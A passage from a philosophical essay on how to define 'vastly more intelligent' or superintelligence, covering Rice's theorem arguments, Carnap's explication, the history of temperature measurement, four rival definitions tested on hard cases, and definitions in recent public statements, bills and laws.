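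José Hernández-Orallo had already created a usable test based on similar ideas, the C-Test. In it, people or machines continue sequences of letters, each rated by a version of complexity that takes computing time into account. The sequence *a, d, g, j* has a complexity of 9 and continues with *m*. The sequence *a, a, z, c, y, e, x* has a complexity of 12 and continues with *g*, because two simpler sequences alternate. Legg and Hutter report that the results for humans were intuitively reasonable, but they object that the test involves no actions.

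*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) argues that no general procedure could recognise a superintelligence. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which covers any property that some programs have and others lack, and that depends only on which outputs a program gives for which inputs. According to the theorem, no procedure can correctly decide, for every program, whether it has such a property. The paper applies this to the property of displaying superintelligence, and concludes that we may not even know when superintelligent machines have arrived.

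Suppose S is a superintelligent program and P is any program. We can write a third program that first runs P and, if P ever stops, behaves exactly like S. If P stops, the third program is superintelligent. If P runs for ever, the third program never does anything. A procedure that could determine whether any given program is superintelligent could therefore also determine whether P stops, and Turing proved that no procedure can do this for every program.

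Matthew Fox replies in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* that intelligence probably depends on speed as well as on outputs. He imagines a version of ChatGPT that takes a year to answer each question, and thinks we would consider it less intelligent. If he is right, Rice's theorem doesn't apply. The example with S and P also fails, because P might run for a billion years before stopping, which would make the third program far too slow to count as superintelligent. Fox concludes that, without a more complete definition of intelligence, nobody has proved either that a general procedure exists or that it doesn't.

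Even if superintelligence is undecidable, a claim that a particular program is superintelligent can still be true or false. Alfonseca and colleagues mention about forty simple programs, each with only five internal states. People believed these programs would run for ever but couldn't prove it. In 2024 an online collaboration called the Busy Beaver Challenge proved that none of them stops. This was true before anyone proved it, even though no single procedure can determine, for every program, whether it stops.

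Once someone has chosen a reference machine, each agent has an exact score on Legg and Hutter's measure, whether or not anyone can calculate it. But nothing we could learn about an agent would determine which machine to use.

Rice's theorem also doesn't prevent us from learning a great deal about a particular machine. It rules out a single procedure that is right about every possible program, including programs that nobody would ever write. Engineers can still study one machine's design and test it on thousands of problems. The results will be evidence and not proof, but they will be much more evidence than we use to judge each other's intelligence.

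## Making the phrase precise without changing the subject

Hoel expects even Einstein to get a fairly low score on Legg and Hutter's measure. If he is right, we could conclude that Einstein was less intelligent than people think, or that the measure tracks something other than intelligence. Any exact definition of a vague word can raise this problem.

### Carnap's four tests

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap gave the name *explication* to the replacement of an inexact concept by a more exact one. Pinder (2018), in *On Strawson's Critique of Explication as a Method in Philosophy*, lists Carnap's four tests for the new concept:

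- **Similarity:** people can use it in most cases where they used the old one.
- **Exactness:** it has explicit rules of use.
- **Fruitfulness:** it helps people to state general laws or theorems.
- **Simplicity:** its rules, and the laws that use it, are simple.

Pinder's first example is the word "planet". After astronomers found Eris, an icy body more massive than Pluto, they couldn't agree whether it was the tenth planet. In 2006 they adopted a definition that excluded both Eris and Pluto, even though almost everyone had called Pluto a planet. Carnap allowed a new concept to exclude clear cases of the old one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* gives his example of whales, which people counted as fish until biologists found it more useful to classify them separately. So a surprising score for Einstein doesn't by itself refute a measure of intelligence.

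Legg and Hutter's measure does well on simplicity, and on exactness once someone has chosen a reference machine. It has been fruitful in mathematics but hasn't led to laws about real minds. It does worst on similarity to the ordinary concept of intelligence.

An explication can also split one concept into two. Suppose a test raises the probability that a patient has a rare disease from 1 per cent to 10 per cent. The test "confirms" the diagnosis in the sense of making it more probable, but not in the sense of making it probably right. Carnap defined the two senses separately, which removed a paradox that came from confusing them. "Intelligence" may also need splitting. Psychologists distinguish *crystallized* intelligence, which is accumulated knowledge and skill, from *fluid* intelligence, which is the capacity for flexible reasoning. Chilson and Schwitzgebel think any way of weighing one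 against the other would be arbitrary.

### Strawson's objection

In 1963 the philosopher P. F. Strawson objected that explication can't solve philosophical problems about everyday concepts. If someone sighs that he wishes he understood the human heart, a physiology textbook won't help him. Strawson thought a scientific definition likewise serves only "to change the subject".

One of his examples is warmth. Suppose a plate feels warm to Jessica and cold to Luke. It can't be both, and neither Jessica nor Luke seems to be mistaken, so perhaps the plate is neither warm nor cold. If we talk about temperature instead, the puzzle disappears, because a thermometer reading doesn't depend on how the plate feels to anyone. But we still don't know what was wrong with the reasoning about warmth.

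Carnap replied that ordinary language is like a pocketknife, useful for a hundred purposes but too crude for some. A bacteriologist who needs very thin slices uses a special cutting tool, and nobody accuses him of avoiding the problem of how to use a pocketknife. Patrick Maher, who defends explication, concedes that this reply fails. Strawson's philosopher wants to understand the everyday concept, whereas the bacteriologist's problem was never about the pocketknife.

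Pinder thinks an explication can change the subject, depending on the problem and on whether the new concept completely replaces the old one. If we keep both, we can compare them and perhaps learn something about the old one.

Whether a precise definition of "intelligence vastly exceeding human intelligence" changes the subject depends on what the person asking wants to know. A measure of success in conflicts might satisfy someone who is afraid of losing a war to a machine. But it would tell very little to someone who wonders whether the machine would understand things that we can't, and that person could fairly complain that we had changed the subject.

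### When a revised concept keeps its topic

The philosopher Herman Cappelen thinks a word can come to cover different things while people go on talking about the same topic. His example in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control* is "family". Two people who draw the boundaries of a family differently can still disagree about what families are like. Cappelen denies that any single feature has to stay the same for a topic to last. He thinks topics last much as societies do. A society can last for centuries while all its members and most of its customs change, because each stage grows out of the one before. He also thinks that whether two people share a topic depends partly on their conversation and on the interests of whoever is interpreting them.

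Tim Sundell and others think that a word keeps its topic by keeping its function. Cappelen replies that people sometimes revise a word because they want to change its function. The example of temperature supports him. People once used "hot" and "cold" mainly to talk about things like baths and cooking. Talk of temperature now also helps engineers design turbines, but few people would say that the engineers have changed the topic.

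McPherson and Plunkett (2021), in *Topic Continuity in Conceptual Engineering and Beyond*, propose that topic continuity comes in degrees. The degree would depend on factors such as whether people can still communicate smoothly and whether the new concept preserves what mattered to them, and the importance of each would vary with context. Redefining "justice" to mean shoes would break continuity completely. *What Topic Continuity Problem?* (2022) argues that even replacing a concept outright can leave the topic unchanged, depending on what is replaced and what the topic was.

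None of these accounts provides a test we could apply to a formula for intelligence. The history of temperature is more helpful because it is a clear case of people extending an everyday comparison far beyond their own experience.

### How "hotter" kept its subject

We can feel that one bath is hotter than another, but nobody can tell by touch whether molten iron is hotter than molten glass. We have used thermometers and other instruments to extend the word "hotter" to furnaces and stars, and we have two good reasons to think it still refers to the same property.

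First, thermometers agree with our senses where we can use both. A bath at 40 °C feels hotter than one at 25 °C to nearly everyone. Physics explains the exceptions. A metal railing, for example, feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature because metal draws heat out of your hand faster. So people could trust the thermometer over their hands without concluding that it measured something else.

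The second reason is that instruments agree with one another where we can't feel anything. This took much longer to achieve. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of notes on a book by the historian and philosopher Hasok Chang, quotes Edmond Halley's complaint in 1693 that every workman marked thermometers by his own private standard. The NYU notes show how much thermometers with different liquids disagreed between 0, for freezing water, and 100, for boiling water:

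| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |

Mercury boils at about 357 °C, so a mercury thermometer is no use in a furnace. In the 1780s the potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of his kilns by how much small pieces of clay shrank. To connect his scale with the mercury scale, he used the expansion of a piece of silver, which he could compare with mercury at low temperatures and with clay at high ones. He calculated that one of his degrees equaled 130 degrees Fahrenheit, which put the melting point of cast iron at almost 18,000 °F, about eight times the modern figure.

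Wedgwood's scale overlapped with an accepted one and was still badly wrong. According to the NYU notes, Chang thinks each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was that they agreed with each other. That agreement matters because methods that depend on different physical effects are unlikely to make the same mistake.

### Whether measures of intelligence agree

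Measures of intelligence partly meet the first condition. They agree with ordinary judgement in obvious cases, such as comparing an adult with a toddler, but teachers' estimates of their pupils' intelligence match test scores only moderately well.

An experiment that Pinder describes suggests how to study this agreement more carefully. Jonah Schupbach tested whether a formula for explanatory power matched people's ordinary idea of a good explanation. He showed participants balls drawn from one of two urns with different mixtures of black and white. After each draw, they judged how well each urn would explain the results so far. One formula came closer to their judgements, on average, than its rivals.

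Someone could similarly show people recordings of unfamiliar animals and machines learning to solve mazes, ask which seemed more intelligent, and compare their answers with a formula's results. If the two disagreed, the people might be wrong, as the hand is about the railing. But we would need to explain their mistake before trusting the formula over their judgment.

The second condition is a bigger problem. Tests mostly agree when they compare people with people or language models with each other, but not when they compare people with models, as the mismatch between abstract puzzles and science questions showed.

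The puzzles and the science questions put different minds ahead, which is a worse problem than the mismatch between mercury and alcohol thermometers. Those thermometers differ on how much hotter one bath is than another, but not on which is hotter. A water thermometer can get the order wrong, because water shrinks as it warms from 0 to 4 °C, but physicists know why this happens and have good reason to reject that thermometer. Nobody has a comparable reason to reject the puzzles or the science questions.

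The measures do agree about some pairs of very different minds. Almost any reasonable battery of tests would rank an adult human above a mouse. So "more intelligent" might keep its meaning in some comparisons with machines but not in others, just as a mercury thermometer works at kitchen temperatures but not in a kiln.

### Four definitions and four hard cases

Earlier sections contain four ways to define when one mind exceeds another. It might dominate the other across tasks, achieve goals in a wider range of environments, learn more efficiently, or beat the other in contests, which is what Elo ratings measure. We can test these definitions on four awkward cases:

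- Evolution produced eyes and brains without planning anything.
- An aircraft company builds jets that none of its employees could design alone.
- An imaginary lookup table, like Ned Block's conversation machine, stores the best expert's answer to every possible question.
- A retired nurse is average at puzzles and arithmetic, but her advice about people's troubles nearly always proves right. It took her fifty years to learn, and she has never won anything or wanted to.

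The table shows whether each would count as more intelligent than an average person:

| | Ordinary judgement | Dominance | Success at goals | Efficient learning | Contests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution | No | No | Only if it has goals | No | Sometimes |
| Company | Disputed | Nearly | Yes | Often not | Yes |
| Lookup table | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Nurse | Yes | Yes | Only if she wants the rewards | Not clearly | No |

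Dominance gives the right answer about evolution, because evolution can't hold a conversation or navigate, and about the nurse, if the list of tasks includes giving advice. It ranks the company above nearly everyone, because the company can give each task to whichever employee does it best. It clearly gets the lookup table wrong, because the table would beat us at every task that consists of answering questions.

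Measuring intelligence by success at goals has the same problem with lookup tables, since a long enough list of AIXI's moves scores almost as well as AIXI. It also doesn't separate ability from motivation. Legg and Hutter's environments give out rewards whether or not the agent wants them, so the nurse might score badly because she didn't care about the points. Counting only people's own goals would be no better, because a man who wants only a quiet garden, and has one, would then be more intelligent than a scientist who has spent her life failing to cure cancer.

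Defining intelligence as efficient learning works best for evolution, which needed billions of years and countless deaths to produce a human brain, and for the lookup table, which never learns. It even fits the common complaint that large companies are stupider than their employees, since a clerk may learn a new payroll system in a week when the company takes two years to adopt it. But the definition conflicts with our judgement about the nurse, because her fifty years of experience count against her.

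Defining intelligence as success in contests changes its meaning the most. Penicillin came into wide use in the 1940s, and within about ten years many hospitals had strains of bacteria that it couldn't kill. Chemists have since designed many new antibiotics, and bacteria have evolved resistance to them too. By this definition, evolution is at least as intelligent as the chemists. Similarly, lookup tables list the perfect move in every chess position with seven pieces or fewer, and the world champion can't beat them from an even position. The definition also treats the nurse as having lost any contest she doesn't enter.

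These losses are not equally serious. Nobody could build the complete lookup table or Block's machine, and a machine of realistic size that answered almost any question well would have to work out most of the answers. The table is therefore a good reason to deny that intelligence just *is* performance, but it doesn't give us much reason to distrust performance as evidence of intelligence. Excluding wise people who win nothing is more serious, because such people exist, and a definition that excludes them might also exclude a machine with excellent judgement and little ambition.

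### Pointing at examples

People talked successfully about water for thousands of years before anyone knew it was H2O. On a view associated with the philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, they could do so because "water" referred to whatever the stuff in rivers and lakes really was. If "intelligence" works the same way, we can point to examples now and discover its nature later.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares suggest something like this in *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, on the website for their 2025 book about the dangers of AI. In the last thirty years, they write, humans have won seventy-seven Nobel Prizes in Chemistry and chimpanzees have won none. Something about human brains also lets us invent agriculture, write novels and build particle accelerators. They recommend using "intelligence" as a label for this phenomenon, which we don't yet understand well, and add that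 you can burn in a forest fire without understanding the chemistry.

For this to work, the examples need to share one underlying property. The green ornamental stones that people called "jade" turned out to be two different minerals, so no single underlying property makes something jade. Whatever lets humans win Nobel Prizes might also be several things, such as language, planning and a strong tendency to learn from others.

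The examples may not point to the brain alone, either, because much of what humans can do depends on culture. The contrast with chimpanzees would fit both "human brain" and "human brain with a university education".

Even if intelligence is a single property, that property might not support the phrase "vastly more intelligent". It would have to be something that a mind could have much more of than we do, and that a machine could have. If it depended on living cells, a machine could do everything better than we do and still have no intelligence, just as a perfect imitation of gold is not gold.

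Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this last problem. They grant that an AI doing research thousands of times faster than the best scientists might not be "truly intelligent" on some definitions, but reply that its effects would be enormous anyway. They use "intelligence" to mean the capabilities themselves, not the processes that produce them. This is sensible in a book about danger, but it means giving up the comparison with water. If "intelligence" means the abilities to predict and steer the world, it has no hidden nature to discover, and we again have to decide which abilities count and how much.

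### Dropping the word

Chilson and Schwitzgebel would give up trying to define superintelligence. They propose abandoning the usual division into narrow AI, artificial general intelligence and superintelligence, but keeping the word "intelligence". They point out that the human standard keeps moving. People once saw chess as a high point of human intellect, then decided it was not enough when machines mastered it. They also argue that human vision, which requires very complex processing, has no obvious place in a definition of intelligence as a single ability. Leaving it out ignores much of what our brains do, but including it seems to group it with unrelated things such as solving verbal puzzles.

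Chilson and Schwitzgebel would replace the old scheme by describing minds as more *familiar* or more *strange*. A dog's intelligence is more familiar to us than an octopus's, and an AI's is stranger than either. This vocabulary is a useful warning against expecting human patterns of strength and weakness. But it can't replace "vastly more intelligent", because an octopus is strange without being superior to us. Chilson and Schwitzgebel themselves need some way to describe general superintelligence, since they think it is much less likely than strange intelligence.

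Another option is to replace "intelligence" with something narrower. *Don't Fear the Reaper*, which discusses whether a machine could rapidly improve itself, replaces general intelligence with the ability to predict. That ability depends on how accurately and quickly the machine calculates, what it assumes at the start and what data it has. Perfect calculation can't be improved, and a machine can't get new data just by thinking. Predictive ability is much more exact than "intelligence" and suits that argument, but it would be a poor substitute in a discussion of whether a machine could write better novels than we do.

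The best reason to keep the general word "intelligent" is that any list of narrower abilities may be incomplete, just as a chimpanzee's list would have left out algebra. "Vastly more intelligent" leaves room for abilities that nobody has thought of, but that also makes the phrase hard to apply.

### Definitions in public and official texts

Public statements now use "superintelligence" for quite different things. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely. It describes systems that would "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition and also leaves open how to count tasks and whether "all humans" means each human individually or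 all humans together. Google DeepMind's 2026 report sets a higher standard by comparing machines with large, well-organised groups of experts.

Other texts set lower standards. In June 2025 Microsoft wrote of a path to "medical superintelligence" after its system correctly diagnosed about 85 per cent of a set of difficult cases, compared with about 20 per cent for doctors working without colleagues or reference books. Under Bostrom's definition, a system that only diagnosed diseases would not be a superintelligence, just as Deep Blue was not.

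A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in September 2025 defines "artificial superintelligence" as AI that can pursue broad objectives on its own for long periods, matches or exceeds human performance in most domains or tasks, and has the potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. This definition could include a machine that merely equalled us, and would exclude one that far surpassed us if it couldn't modify itself. Its performance standard is also almost the same as the one in a 2025 Google DeepMind statement, quoted by Chilson and Schwitzgebel, which defines artificial *general* intelligence as AI "at least as capable as humans at most cognitive tasks".

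The bill's definition may suit its purpose, since lawmakers care about losing control of a machine whether or not it is vastly more intelligent than we are. But people who read that Congress is discussing superintelligence could easily imagine a much more capable machine than the bill describes.

Some laws avoid having to define intelligence by measuring the computing used to train a model instead. California's law on frontier AI, signed in September 2025, applies to models whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. An inspector can check that number, but it is a poor measure of intelligence because a better method can produce a more capable model with less computing.
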